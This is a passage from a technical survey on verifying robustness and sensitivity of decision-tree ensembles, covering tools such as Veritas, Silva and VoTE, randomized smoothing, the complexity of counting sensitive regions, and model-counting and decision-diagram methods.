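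The merging method is sound at every level and complete once all trees are in one group. With groups of two, a 200-tree model would need eight rounds to get there, and the later rounds are usually too expensive. Chen and colleagues stopped early and compared their certificates with exact radii from the integer programming encoding. These are their averages for ordinary boosted models:

| Data set | Certificate | Exact radius | Time for certificate | Time for exact radius |
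|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.001 s | 0.012 s |
| Diabetes | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.018 s | 0.061 s |
| IJCNN | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.10 s | 4.6 s |
| Web spam | 0.0005 | 0.00076 | 0.40 s | 47 s |
| Forest cover | 0.022 | 0.028 | 3.4 s | 355 s |
| Handwritten digits | 0.011 | 0.011 | 5.1 s | 367 s |
| Higgs | 0.0022 | 0.0028 | 1.3 s | 68 min |

The certificates reach between 66% and 100% of the exact radius. This comparison is only approximate for the last three data sets, because the exact averages cover 50 inputs and the certificate averages cover 500. Relaxing the integer program to allow fractional values is a poor alternative to merging. On Higgs, this relaxation took 50 minutes and certified a radius of only 0.00035.

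On a robustly trained digit model with 200 trees, the method verified 78% of the test images against changes of up to 0.2 per pixel. It took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about 10 minutes for the exact method.

The neighbourhood can be any box, so the same method can test individual features. If we let one feature take any value and fix the others, a proof of robustness over that box shows that this feature alone cannot change the decision on this input. In the two-tree example at x = 4.5, y = 1, changing y alone cannot change the class because the score is negative for every y, but changing x to any value below 3 flips it. This tests sensitivity at one known input, which helps explain a particular decision.

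### Veritas

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) identifies three weaknesses in merging. The method has only a few rounds, each exponentially harder than the last, so it often stalls early. It does not prioritise the leaves that determine the bound. It also produces a concrete counterexample only if it runs to the end.

Their tool Veritas builds up one combination of leaves at a time. Each partial combination s gets the score

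f(s) = g(s) + h(s),

where g(s) is the sum of the leaf values chosen so far and h(s) adds the highest leaf value still reachable in each remaining tree. The score f(s) is thus an upper bound on every way of completing s. Veritas always extends the partial combination with the highest f, a strategy known as A* search.

In the three-tree example, the search for the highest score goes as follows:

1. With no leaves chosen, the bound is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7.
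2. Veritas tries each leaf of Tree 1. After the +4 leaf, x must be below 3, so Tree 2 can add at most 1 and Tree 3 must add −1, for a bound of 4. After the +1 leaf the bound is 1, and after the −2 leaf it is also 1.
3. Veritas continues from the +4 leaf and adds Tree 2's +1 leaf and Tree 3's −1 leaf. The combination is complete and has a score of 4.
4. Every other partial combination has a bound of at most 1, so 4 is the maximum.

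The search never has to complete a combination that begins with the other two leaves of Tree 1.

Veritas can also stop at any time and return upper and lower bounds on the maximum score. The upper bound is the highest f among the unfinished combinations, and the lower bound is the score of the best complete combination so far. To find complete combinations early, Veritas multiplies h by a factor below 1, which favours combinations with few trees left. For an input with a negative score, an upper bound below 0 proves that the class cannot change, while a lower bound of 0 or more means that Veritas has found an input that changes it. If neither holds when time runs out, the answer is unknown. Veritas is sound throughout, and complete if it has enough time and memory.

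Devos and colleagues tested Veritas on a digit model with 50 trees of depth 5 per class. They drew 1,260 random pairs of an image and a target class, and computed ten bounds for each pair, with 10 seconds per bound. Veritas produced a tighter score bound than merging every time. This led to a better certificate in only 15.5% of the searches, because a binary search uses only the sign of the bound. The larger benefit is that Veritas proved its distance was exact in 99% of cases, which means that no better certificate existed.

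The harder tests used 2,160 random constraints on the inputs for each of four data sets, and the task was to find the highest score under each constraint. The ensembles had 25 to 500 trees of depth 3 to 8, and each run was limited to 30 seconds. Veritas found the exact maximum three to five times as often as merging did. The gap between its upper and lower bounds was at most 50% of the upper bound in more than 95% of cases on three data sets, and in 69% of cases on Higgs. A gap of 50% may still leave the sign of the score undetermined, so these percentages are not the share of questions Veritas settled. The 2021 version, also titled *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, emphasizes the quality of its robustness estimates under strict time limits, which matter when a team has thousands of records to check.

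### More than two classes

Earlier methods, including merging and the first version of Veritas, handle multiple classes by comparing them two at a time. In *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024) prove that this can give wrong answers about whether an attacker can change the prediction to a particular class.

One example is a three-tree forest with classes 0, 1 and 2, and features for age, height and body mass index. A person aged 32 with a height of 175 and a body mass index of 20 gets the scores 15, 6 and 18, so class 0 outscores class 1. At a height of 201, the scores are 16, 20 and 8, so class 0 outscores class 2. A pairwise verifier, which compares class 0 with one rival at a time, finds both inputs and wrongly reports that class 0 is reachable. No input makes class 0 outscore both rivals at once, so the forest never predicts class 0.

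For such a targeted attack, pairwise comparison can only err by producing a false alarm. If there is a rival that class 0 cannot beat anywhere in the neighbourhood, the model never predicts class 0 there, so a pairwise proof of safety remains valid. Pairwise comparison is also exact for ordinary robustness, because the original class loses if any rival beats it. The certificates by Chen and colleagues are therefore still valid.

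The new version of Veritas tracks all classes together. For each partial combination, it computes the highest score the target class can still reach and the lowest score each rival can still have. It subtracts the largest of the rivals' lowest scores from the target's highest score. If the result is below 0, no way of completing the combination can lead to the target class. Devos and colleagues report that the pairwise approach gave incorrect results 7% to 30% of the time on benchmark data sets.

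### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation is a technique from program analysis that runs a program on a set of inputs at once and computes a set that contains every possible output. *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) introduces Silva, a tool that applies this technique to tree ensembles. Silva passes a box of inputs through every tree, collects the reachable leaves and computes a range of scores for each class.

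Suppose the score ranges for four classes are 4 to 6, 0 to 2, 5 to 7 and 1 to 4. The second class can't win, since its highest score of 2 is below the first class's lowest score of 4. The fourth can't win either, because its highest score is 4 and the third class always scores at least 5. The first and third classes remain possible. If only the original class had remained, Silva would have proved robustness.

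This check is sound because the ranges include every possible score. To also be complete, a verifier must be able to split the input set exactly where the trees do. Boxes can do this if each test involves one feature and the tool records whether a box includes each of its edges, as the two-tree example requires at x = 3. For trees that test sums or differences of two features, Ranzato and Zanella suggest octagons instead.

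One example used to illustrate Silva is a forest of 100 trees of depth up to 100. The forest correctly classifies an image as a 7, but changing the brightness of some pixels by one level produces a tie between 2 and 7. Silva counts a tie as a failure. A deployed model would return one of the two digits, so its tie-breaking rule determines whether this attack succeeds.

VoTE, the tool by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, combines the same kind of range computation with gradual refinement. A separate property checker takes each box and its score range and returns "pass", "fail" or "unsure". If the result is "unsure", VoTE splits the box along the leaves of one tree and checks each piece.

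In the three-tree example with x = 4.5, y = 1 and r = 1.5, Tree 1 outputs −2, Tree 2 between −3 and 1, and Tree 3 between −1 and 2. The score therefore lies between −6 and 1, so the check is inconclusive. Cutting along Tree 1 changes nothing, since the whole box reaches one leaf. Cutting along Tree 2 separates x below 5, where the score is −2, from x of 5 or more, where it is −3. Both pieces pass, so VoTE certifies r = 1.5. Once VoTE has cut along every tree, each piece has a single score, so the method is complete as well as sound. Ranzato and Zanella objected that nobody had formally proved this for VoTE. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani responded by formalising the algorithm in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021).

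Refinement greatly reduced running time. In Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's vehicle collision study, VoTE took 1,637 seconds to check 3,000 inputs on a forest with 25 trees of depth 15 when it listed every region, and 2 seconds with refinement. The digit images were harder to check. When every pixel could change slightly, the whole test set took about two hours on a forest with 50 trees of depth 10, and models with 75 trees of depth 10 did not finish. In one of the longer runs, a single image took up 34% of the time.

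### Silva and VoTE on the same models

Urban and Miné describe Silva as generally faster than VoTE and able to handle larger models, based on Ranzato and Zanella's experiments with up to 150 trees of depth 10. But those experiments used different models and time limits for the two tools. In 2021, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani repeated the comparison on Silva's own digit models, with one processor core and 60 seconds per image for both tools:

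| Model | Time: Silva | Time: VoTE | Memory: Silva | Memory: VoTE | Unsolved: Silva | Unsolved: VoTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, 25 trees, depth 10 | 51 s | 21 s | 4,479 MB | 96 MB | 0 | 0 |
| Forest, 50 trees, depth 10 | 6,664 s | 4,101 s | 51,344 MB | 127 MB | 33 | 20 |
| Forest, 75 trees, depth 5 | 9,710 s | 7,860 s | 51,328 MB | 68 MB | 91 | 84 |
| Boosted, 100 trees, depth 10 | 136 s | 83 s | 9,591 MB | 155 MB | 0 | 0 |
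| Boosted, 150 trees, depth 10 | 7,745 s | 6,795 s | 34,589 MB | 231 MB | 73 | 68 |

Each team found its own tool faster, but the second comparison is more trustworthy because the conditions were equal. The tools differ in speed by a factor of at most about 2.5, and they differ far more in memory use. VoTE follows one chain of cuts at a time, and no chain is longer than the number of trees, so its memory use grows only linearly with that number. This also makes it easy to run many copies in parallel. On 32 cores, the forest with 75 trees took 296 seconds instead of 7,860, although 11 more images timed out.

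The two VoTE studies also show that model size is a poor guide to verification time. In 2019, VoTE took 23,292 seconds to check a boosted digit model with 50 trees of depth 10. In 2021, the same version of VoTE took 2 seconds to check a boosted digit model of the same size, trained by Ranzato and Zanella. Most of the difference probably comes from the training settings, since newer hardware can't explain a factor of more than 10,000.

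### Collision avoidance

Because VoTE keeps the property checker separate, it can prove other properties of the same kind of box. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani demonstrated this on ACAS Xu, an early prototype of an aircraft collision avoidance system. The system advises the operator to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or reports no conflict. Researchers had earlier compressed its large lookup table into 45 neural networks and written ten requirements for them. Under one requirement, if the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the system must either repeat that advisory or report no conflict.

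The original training data is not public, so Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani sampled inputs and used the networks' outputs as labels. They replaced every sample that violated a requirement. They then trained 45 boosted models, each with 200 trees of depth 10, and all were more than 95% accurate.

VoTE found seven violations, spread over four of the ten requirements, although the training and test data contained none. Most checks took about a second per model, and the slowest took around ten minutes. These models are larger than the digit models on which VoTE timed out, but they have only a few inputs instead of 784 pixels. The requirements are basic sanity checks, as Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani point out, so passing all ten would not show that the system is safe.

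### Rotated and rescaled images

Tilting a camera slightly changes many pixels by large amounts, so a small maximum-norm neighbourhood does not cover the resulting images. *Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles against Real-World Composite Geometric Perturbations* (Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2023) extended VoTE to rotation, scaling and shifts combined with changes in lighting.

Their method computes a range for each pixel. It rotates the image in small steps, records the pixel's lowest and highest values, and widens this range to allow for darker and brighter light. In their example, a pixel takes the values 6, 2, 3, 1 and 4 during a rotation, and the light can change the value by 1 in either direction, so the range is 0 to 7. The ranges of all pixels form a box, which VoTE can check as usual.

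They applied this to handwritten digits rotated by up to 10 degrees in 1,001 steps, and to handwritten letters scaled by up to 10% in either direction in 201 steps. In each case, they doubled the training set with randomly rotated or scaled copies and checked 10,000 test images. The models still had far lower robustness than accuracy. Adding trees improved accuracy but reduced robustness. Most checks took a fraction of a second per model.

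The low robustness is partly due to the box itself. A rotation changes all pixels together, but the box allows each pixel to take any value in its range independently of the others. The box therefore contains many images that no rotation can produce, and a failure on one of them is a false alarm. The method is also not strictly sound, because a pixel could go beyond its recorded range between two steps. This is unlikely to matter much with steps of 0.01 degrees, but VoTE's guarantee applies to the box and not strictly to every angle. For neural networks, Balunović and colleagues combine sampling with a mathematical bound on the changes between sampled angles.

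### Other ways to measure distance

The maximum norm lets an attacker change every feature by the full amount. The ℓp norms offer alternatives. They measure a change δ as

(|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p),

so p = 1 adds up the changes and p = 2 gives the ordinary straight-line distance. By convention, p = 0 counts the features that change, and p = ∞ is the maximum norm.

In the two-tree example, the input x = 4.5, y = 5 has a score of −4. To become positive, x must fall below 3 and y below 4. The exact radius depends on the norm:

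| Norm | Radius |
|---|---|
| p = 0 | 2 features |
| p = 1 | 2.5 |
| p = 2 | about 1.80 |
| p = ∞ | 1.5 |

The clique method relies on the neighbourhood being a box, which is true only for the maximum norm. In an example with p = 1 and an allowed distance of 2, Tree 1's +1 leaf is 1.5 away from the input, Tree 2's +1 leaf is 1 away, and the two leaves overlap. A method that checks only these three facts would count both leaves as reachable at once, for a score of 2, but their overlap is 2.5 away. Unless the verifier measured the distance to the overlap directly, its result would still be sound, but it would fail to prove a property that holds.

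For ensembles of depth-1 trees, exact verification is easy in the maximum norm, but in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees*, Wang and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete for every p strictly between 0 and ∞. It is also easy at p = 0, because an attacker who may change k features picks the k that do the most damage. A single tree of any depth can be verified in linear time for any p by computing the distance from the input to each leaf. For ensembles of depth-1 trees in the maximum norm, the exact check in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* also gives the exact share of test inputs that the model misclassifies or that an attacker could make it misclassify.

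No norm describes every attacker, and Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese argue in *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2020) that the maximum norm, the only one Silva supports, is too simple for realistic threats. They convert the tree and the attacker's possible changes into a small program without loops, then analyse that program. According to Urban and Miné, the approach extends to ensembles but, unlike Silva and VoTE, is not complete.

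### Smoothing for depth-1 trees

Randomised smoothing changes the model and then certifies the new one. It adds random noise to the input many times and returns the class that appears most often. For noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a standard result guarantees that a two-class smoothed model keeps its class within a straight-line distance of

σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is the probability that a noisy copy of the input gets that class, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For neural networks, p has to be estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

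*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth et al., 2022) shows that depth-1 trees need no sampling. Each tree tests one feature and the noise is independent across features, so a program can compute p exactly, which makes the certificate deterministic. The method can also certify numerical and categorical features jointly, which suits tabular data.

Such a certificate applies to the smoothed model and can be false for the original one. Suppose a model has two depth-1 trees and predicts "positive" only if x is below 3 and y is at least 4. For the input x = 4.5, y = 1 with σ = 1, the noise moves x below 3 with probability 0.067 and y to 4 or more with probability 0.00135, so a noisy copy is positive with probability about 0.00009. The formula then gives a certified radius of about 3.75, but the original model turns positive at a distance of 3.35. A team that relies on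 the certificate therefore has to deploy the smoothed model.

Within this limit the method is sound but not complete, because p alone does not determine the exact radius. The method also requires every tree to have depth 1. In deeper trees, a leaf depends on several features at once, so their contributions can no longer be separated.

### Newer results and older timings

The running times of merging, Veritas, Silva and VoTE were competitive between 2019 and 2021 and are now mainly of historical interest. The comparisons with integer programming are probably the most outdated. In 2026, SViM used integer programming to decide sensitivity, a harder problem, on ensembles with up to 800 trees. Exact radii may therefore be fast enough to compute for some models on which Chen and colleagues found them too slow, so it makes sense to try the exact method before settling for a bound.

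Newer verifiers exist too. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) cites one that Matsunaga and Yoshimura published in 2024.

*Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) instead measures distance by the paths that inputs take through the trees. It reports deterministic certificates in this path metric for five data sets, covering both classification and regression. In the two-tree example, the inputs x = 1 and x = 2 with the same y follow identical paths, so the distance between them is zero. The inputs x = 2.99 and x = 3 follow different paths although they are almost equal. The paper states that its certificates do not cover arbitrary changes to the raw input, so a team that wants to know how much sensor error a decision can tolerate still needs a certificate in the sensor's units.

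## Counting sensitive regions exactly

A robustness certificate describes one input, and a sensitivity solver stops at the first violating pair it finds. That pair proves that the model is sensitive but gives little information about the rest of the input space, so the solver returns the same answer whether the model has one sensitive pair or a trillion.

In the two-tree example with G = 3.5 and d = 1, a solver might return the inputs (x = 2, y = 1) and (x = 4, y = 1). If a developer then changes the −3 leaf of Tree 2 to 0, the number of sensitive regions falls from five to two, but the solver can still return the same pair, so the developer doesn't see the improvement. A yes-or-no check also can't rank features when a model is sensitive to all of them, as Ahmad and colleagues reported for one model with 23 features. Varshney and colleagues observe that solvers often return pairs far from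 the training data, so the pair may not be typical of the model's sensitive inputs.

### Pairs, regions, volume and probability

Counting can answer these questions, but "how sensitive" can mean at least four different quantities. They differ even in the two-tree example, again with G = 3.5 and d = 1. The last row uses the 100 training records from the discussion of realistic counterexamples.

| Quantity | Result |
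|---|---|
| Pairs of regions that violate the property | 3 |
| Regions that belong to at least one such pair | 5 of 9, or 56% |
| Volume of these regions, with x and y uniform between 0 and 10 | 34% |
| Share of training records in these regions | 40% |

The number of pairs depends heavily on how the scores are distributed. Suppose the sensitive feature has 21 bands, d doesn't limit the change, and for some fixed values of the other features ten bands have a low score and eleven a high one. These 21 regions form 110 pairs. If only one band had a low score, all 21 regions would still be sensitive, but they would form only 20 pairs. Counting regions avoids this because each sensitive region counts once, however many pairs it belongs to. Naik and colleagues count regions, which they consider more useful than counting pairs.

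The share of regions depends on where the thresholds are, as in the earlier example with an extra threshold at x = 4. A redundant threshold at y = 1 would raise the share from 56% to 67% (8 of 12 regions) without changing the model's behavior.

Volume doesn't have this weakness, but it needs a range for every feature. If the range of x and y is widened from 0–10 to 0–100, the sensitive share of the volume falls from 34% to 3.9%, because most of the added space lies beyond the last thresholds. For a feature with no natural upper limit, such as income, the result depends largely on the range the analyst chooses.

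A bank or hospital usually wants to know the probability under real data, which is easy to estimate without a counter when there is a single sensitive feature. We take each record, run the model for every permitted band of that feature, and check whether the score moves by more than G. In the example, it does for 40 of the 100 records. Like any estimate from a test set, this one can easily miss rare problems.

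Naik and colleagues imagine a regulator who requires a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. The regulator would have to specify whether the 1% is a share of volume or of regions, since a model could meet the limit by volume and exceed it by regions.

### Weights that turn a count into a volume

An ordinary model counter gives every satisfying assignment the same weight. *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting* (Bryant, 2025) describes the more general problem, in which each variable has one weight for true and another for false. An assignment's weight is the product of the weights of its values, and the weighted count is the total weight of all satisfying assignments.

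These weights can reproduce the widths of the bands. For x and y between 0 and 10, the following choice works:

| Threshold bit | Weight if 1 | Weight if 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x < 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| x < 5 | 2 | 5 |
| y < 2 | 1 | 1 |
| y < 4 | 2 | 6 |

Band A has both x bits equal to 1, so its weight is 1.5 × 2 = 3, which equals its width. Band B has weight 1 × 2 = 2 and band C has weight 1 × 5 = 5. The three bands of y have weights 2, 2 and 6. The weight of a region is then its area, and the five sensitive regions add up to 6 + 4 + 10 + 4 + 10 = 34 out of a total area of 100.

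Replacing the widths with the share of records in each band turns the count into a probability, but it treats the features as independent, as SViM's product of shares does. In the 100 records, 10% have y below 2, 30% have y from 2 to below 4, and 30% have x of 3 or more. The weighted count is 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 19%, less than half of the true 40%. A better estimate needs a model of how the features depend on each other, such as a Bayesian network, written into the formula with extra variables and clauses. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on the accuracy of that model.

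Weighted counts also raise a numerical problem, because they multiply many small numbers. When Bryant evaluated 1,000 combinations of formulas and random weights in ordinary double precision, 628 failed because a value became too large or too small to store. Storing the exponent separately solves this. Bryant proves that if no weight is negative, the result then has at least eight correct digits for formulas with up to ten million variables. Band widths and shares of records are never negative, so the guarantee covers them. The 2020 model counting competition required less precision, accepting any weighted count within 10% of the reference value. Later competitions tightened this to 0.1%.

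### Why counting is #P-hard

Counting sensitive regions is #P-hard. We can prove this with the earlier reduction from 3-SAT for the gap definition. In that reduction, changing the extra feature z moves the score by more than m − 0.5 exactly when all m clauses are true. Each satisfying assignment therefore produces two sensitive regions, one with z = 0 and one with z = 1, and no other region is sensitive.

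The small instance used earlier, (a or b or c) and (not a or not b or not c), has six satisfying assignments out of eight. The ensemble built from it has 16 regions, of which 12 are sensitive. In general, the number of satisfying assignments is half the number of sensitive regions, so a fast algorithm for counting sensitive regions would solve a standard #P-hard problem.

Counting sensitive regions can be hard even when deciding sensitivity is easy. If every clause has only two variables, satisfiability can be decided in polynomial time, and so can sensitivity for the ensembles that the reduction produces from such formulas. But Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the satisfying assignments of these formulas is #P-hard. Since the number of sensitive regions and the number of satisfying assignments differ only by a factor of two, counting sensitive regions is #P-hard too.

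For trees of depth 1, if sensitivity means a change of class, the reduction from subset sum again produces twice as many sensitive regions as there are subsets with the target sum. Counting these subsets is #P-hard, so counting the sensitive regions is too. For example, with the integers 3, 5 and 6 and the target 8, only the subset {3, 5} has the right sum, so two of the 16 regions are sensitive. As with deciding, the problem is hard only when the integers are very large. When they are small, we can extend the list of reachable sums by storing how many subsets lead to each sum. Under the gap definition with one sensitive feature, counting is easy for depth-1 trees. We count the bands of that feature that have a partner and multiply this number by the band counts of all other features.

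Counting sensitive regions can be hard even for a single deep tree, although deciding sensitivity for a single tree is in P. For example, the formula "(a and b) or c" can be encoded in a tree that first splits the sensitive feature x into three bands. The tree outputs 0 in the lowest band, 1 in the middle band if a and b are true, 1 in the top band if c is true, and 0 otherwise. If a, b and c make the formula true, at least one band outputs 1 and the lowest outputs 0, so every band has a partner when G = 0.5 and there is no limit on d. If the formula is false, all three bands output 0 and none has a partner. Five of the eight assignments make the formula true, so 3 × 5 = 15 of the 24 regions are sensitive.

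The same construction works for any formula that joins "and" terms with "or", and counting the satisfying assignments of such formulas is also #P-hard. But pairs are easy to count for a single tree. We go through all pairs of leaves, multiply the numbers of bands they allow, and add up the results. Regions are harder to count because one region can belong to many pairs and must be counted only once. With one sensitive feature and d = 1, each region has at most two possible partners, and regions are again easy to count for a single tree.

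### Published results on counting

*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) compares seven families of classifiers on nine queries, one of which is to count the inputs in a given class. All nine queries are tractable for single decision trees, but none is tractable for random forests or boosted trees. Counting sensitive regions can still be hard for a single tree, as described above, because each input counted must also have a partner, whereas counting the inputs in a class only requires adding up the sizes of that class's leaves.

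*Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) shows that any formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), meaning clauses joined by "and", can be converted in linear time into an equivalent random forest that decides by majority vote. One way is to build a tree for each of the m clauses and add m − 1 trees that always vote "no". The forest then has 2m − 1 trees, and "yes" wins only if all m clause trees vote for it. Counting the satisfying assignments of a CNF formula is #P-hard, so counting the inputs that such a forest accepts is #P-hard too.

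Bassan and colleagues find that an ensemble of only two linear models is intractable to interpret in every setting they analyse. An ensemble of two trees is much easier to interpret, because a verifier can compare the trees' leaves directly.

### Counting with a formula in conjunctive normal form

One exact method writes the definition of a sensitive region as a CNF formula and passes it to a general model counter. The formula describes a region together with a partner, so in the two-tree example it needs these variables:

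- four threshold bits for the region: x < 3, x < 5, y < 2 and y < 4
- two threshold bits for the partner, x′ < 3 and x′ < 5, since both share the same y bits
- auxiliary variables that record which leaves the region and its partner reach, and the binary digits and carries needed to add up the leaf values

The clauses encode the ordering constraints, the rules of the trees, the addition, the limit d and the requirement that the two scores differ by more than G. Binary addition needs whole numbers, so the leaf values have to be rounded first. Naik and colleagues keep three decimal places.

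*Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* also proves that, in general, forests cannot be translated into CNF formulas of polynomial size without auxiliary variables. These variables do not change the count as long as the threshold bits determine their values, because each combination of region and partner then has exactly one satisfying assignment.

The partner's bits do change the count. In the example, the formula has six satisfying assignments:

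| y | Region | Partner | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2 | A | B | 5, −1 |
| below 2 | B | A | −1, 5 |
| below 2 | B | C | −1, −5 |
| below 2 | C | B | −5, −1 |
| 2 to below 4 | B | C | −1, −5 |
| 2 to below 4 | C | B | −5, −1 |

An ordinary model counter would return 6, which is twice the number of pairs. Counting regions requires projected model counting, in which the user names a set of variables and the program counts the assignments to them that can be extended to a solution of the whole formula. Projecting onto the region's four bits merges the two rows for band B with y below 2, leaving five regions.

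Projection can make the problem harder in theory. For a fixed d, a program can test every possible partner of a region in polynomial time. If many features are sensitive and d is unlimited, even deciding whether a single region has a partner is NP-hard. A projected counter has to decide this for every region it counts.

### How Ganak counts

Most exact counters work like SAT solvers that continue after the first solution. *Stable Model Counting and Its Application in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2014) illustrates the method with a formula of four clauses, which we can write with the variables p, q, r, s and t:

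(not q or p), (not r or not p or q), (not s or r), (not t or r).

If p, q and r are true, all four clauses hold whatever s and t are. The counter can therefore record 2² = 4 solutions at once instead of finding each of them. We can save more work by starting with r:

1. If r is true, the last two clauses hold and the first two require p and q to be equal. The pair p, q has two solutions and the pair s, t has four, and neither pair affects the other, so there are 2 × 4 = 8 solutions.
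2. If r is false, s and t must be false too. Only "not q or p" remains, and it has three solutions.

The formula has 11 solutions. Parts that don't share variables, such as the part with p and q and the part with s and t in step 1, are called components. The same component can come up many times in a large search, so the counter stores each component's count in a cache and looks it up the next time.

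Ganak uses this approach and builds on the older counter SharpSAT. Its main addition, according to *The Model Counting Competitions 2021-2023* (2025), is probabilistic component caching. To save memory, Ganak identifies each stored component by a short hash code instead of its full description. Two different components can occasionally get the same code, in which case Ganak would reuse the wrong count. Ganak also has its own rules for choosing the next variable and the value to try first.

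Ganak's count is therefore exact only with a stated probability, 1 − δ. *CCDD* (2022), which compares several counters, uses the default of δ = 0.05. Ganak's count is usually exactly right, while an approximate count is usually off by a small amount, but when Ganak is wrong, nothing limits the size of the error. A team that needs a proof of the number can reduce δ or use a counter that caches complete components.

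Counting regions requires projection, which not every exact counter supports. *Model Counting in the Wild* (2024) notes that two strong counters, ExactMC and SharpSAT-TD, don't support it, whereas Ganak does. In the procedure given in *Fast Converging Anytime Model Counting* (2022), the program branches only on the projection variables, which here are the bits of the region. Once a component contains none of them, the program checks whether it is satisfiable and counts it as 1 or 0. For band B with y below 2, the program adds 1 because a partner exists, although there are two partners. The drawback is that the program can no longer branch on whichever variable would split the formula best.

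Another kind of exact counter finds a solution, excludes it and searches again, as Gisolfi's tool does with counterexamples. *Sound Probabilistic #SAT with Projection* (2016) reports that such counters often support projection and can read formulas of hundreds of megabytes, but perform poorly when there are many solutions. A model can easily have trillions of sensitive regions, so this approach suits only models with almost no sensitive regions.

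### Adding the trees as decision diagrams

The CNF encoding turns the raw score into thousands of small clauses about digits and carries, whereas decision diagrams keep it as a number. An algebraic decision diagram (ADD) is like a decision tree over threshold bits, except that every path tests the bits in the same order and identical parts are stored only once, so several branches can lead to the same node.

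To add two ADDs, a program goes through them together and adds the numbers at their leaves. For the two-tree example, let the order be x < 3, y < 2, y < 4, x < 5. The sum of the trees then has eight nodes:

| Node | Test | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x < 3 | node 2 | node 5 |
| 2 | y < 2 | node 3 | node 4 |
| 3 | y < 4 | node 6 | score 2 |
| 4 | y < 4 | node 7 | score −1 |
| 5 | y < 4 | node 8 | score −4 |
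| 6 | x < 5 | score 5 | score 1 |
| 7 | x < 5 | score 2 | score −2 |
| 8 | x < 5 | score −1 | score −5 |

For x = 4, y = 1, the path goes from node 1 to node 5, then to node 8 and the score −1, as before.

Nodes 1 and 2 come from Tree 1, and the rest are three copies of Tree 2, one for each output of Tree 1: nodes 3 and 6 for +4, nodes 4 and 7 for +1, and nodes 5 and 8 for −2. If the −2 leaf of Tree 1 were +1, two of the copies would be identical and the diagram would shrink to six nodes.

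Some paths in the table are impossible. Node 3, for example, leads to a score of 2 if y is below 2 but not below 4. We therefore have to send all paths that break an ordering constraint to a separate leaf. This increases the diagram to 11 nodes, partly because ruling out these paths requires testing y < 2 even when x is 3 or more.

### Partial sums and variable order

Capelli, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *A canonical generalization of OBDD* that the smallest binary decision diagram for a given order of the bits is unique, and that its size is determined by how many different functions can remain after some of the bits are known. The same reasoning applies to ADDs. In an ensemble, two partial inputs leave different functions if the leaf values so far have different sums, or if later trees still depend on bits in which the inputs differ.

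The number of distinct sums can grow exponentially with the number of trees, even when the trees are simple. If 20 trees of depth 1 each test a different feature and output 0 or 1, the total has only 21 possible values. If the first tree instead outputs 0 or 1, the second 0 or 2, the third 0 or 4 and so on, all 2^20 totals are different and the diagram needs more than a million leaves, whatever the order of the variables. Trained leaf values look more like the second case because they are long decimals that rarely coincide. Rounding them to three decimal places limits the number of different totals, but the count is then for the rounded model, not the original.

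The order of the variables affects the diagram's size when trees combine features. Suppose each of 20 trees has its own two bits, pᵢ and qᵢ, and outputs 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. With the order p₁, q₁, p₂, q₂ and so on, the diagram only needs to distinguish the possible sums so far, and it has 420 nodes. If all the p bits come before all the q bits, the diagram has over a million nodes because it must distinguish every combination of p bits, since a different set of q bits affects the sum for each one.

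In this example every tree has its own bits, so a good order is obvious. In a trained ensemble, most trees share features with many others, so an order that keeps one tree's bits together usually separates another's. Using the order x < 3, x < 5, y < 2, y < 4 increases even the two-tree example from 8 nodes to 11, before adding the ordering constraints.

Naik and colleagues found that the single-diagram method was faster than the CNF method on small ensembles but ran out of memory or time on larger ones. It finished 153 of their 3,194 benchmark instances, while Ganak finished 721.

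Capelli and colleagues propose tree decision diagrams, which may help. These diagrams arrange the variables in a tree instead of a single sequence. They still allow fast counting and have a unique smallest form, and they stay small for some families of formulas whose ordinary diagrams become too large. Because they represent Boolean functions, using them for an ensemble would require either writing its numerical sums as bits or extending the method to numbers.

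### The published ExactCount procedure

Naik and colleagues describe how to count sensitive regions with a single diagram in a procedure called ExactCount. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Convert every tree to an ADD and add them all.
2. Make a copy of the sum and rename the sensitive bits in the copy, so that they can differ from the originals.
3. Subtract the original from the copy. Each leaf now holds the difference between the scores of a partner and a region.
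4. Replace each leaf by 1 if the difference is greater than G and by 0 otherwise, and allow at most d sensitive bits to differ.
5. Count the satisfying assignments of the resulting binary diagram.

As the preprint prints it, this procedure doesn't compute the number that the paper defines. On the two-tree example with G = 3.5 and d = 1, it returns 3 instead of 5. The definition uses the absolute difference between the scores, but step 4 accepts only positive differences, so the procedure finds each pair in one direction only. Step 5 then counts combinations of a region and a partner, because no step removes the partner's bits. Both corrections are necessary:

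| | Positive differences only | Absolute differences |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's bits kept | 3 | 6 |
| Partner's bits projected out | 3 | 5 |

The two 3s in the table have different meanings. If the procedure keeps the partner's bits, it counts three pairs. If it projects them out, it counts the three regions that have a partner with a much higher score and misses regions whose partners all have lower scores.

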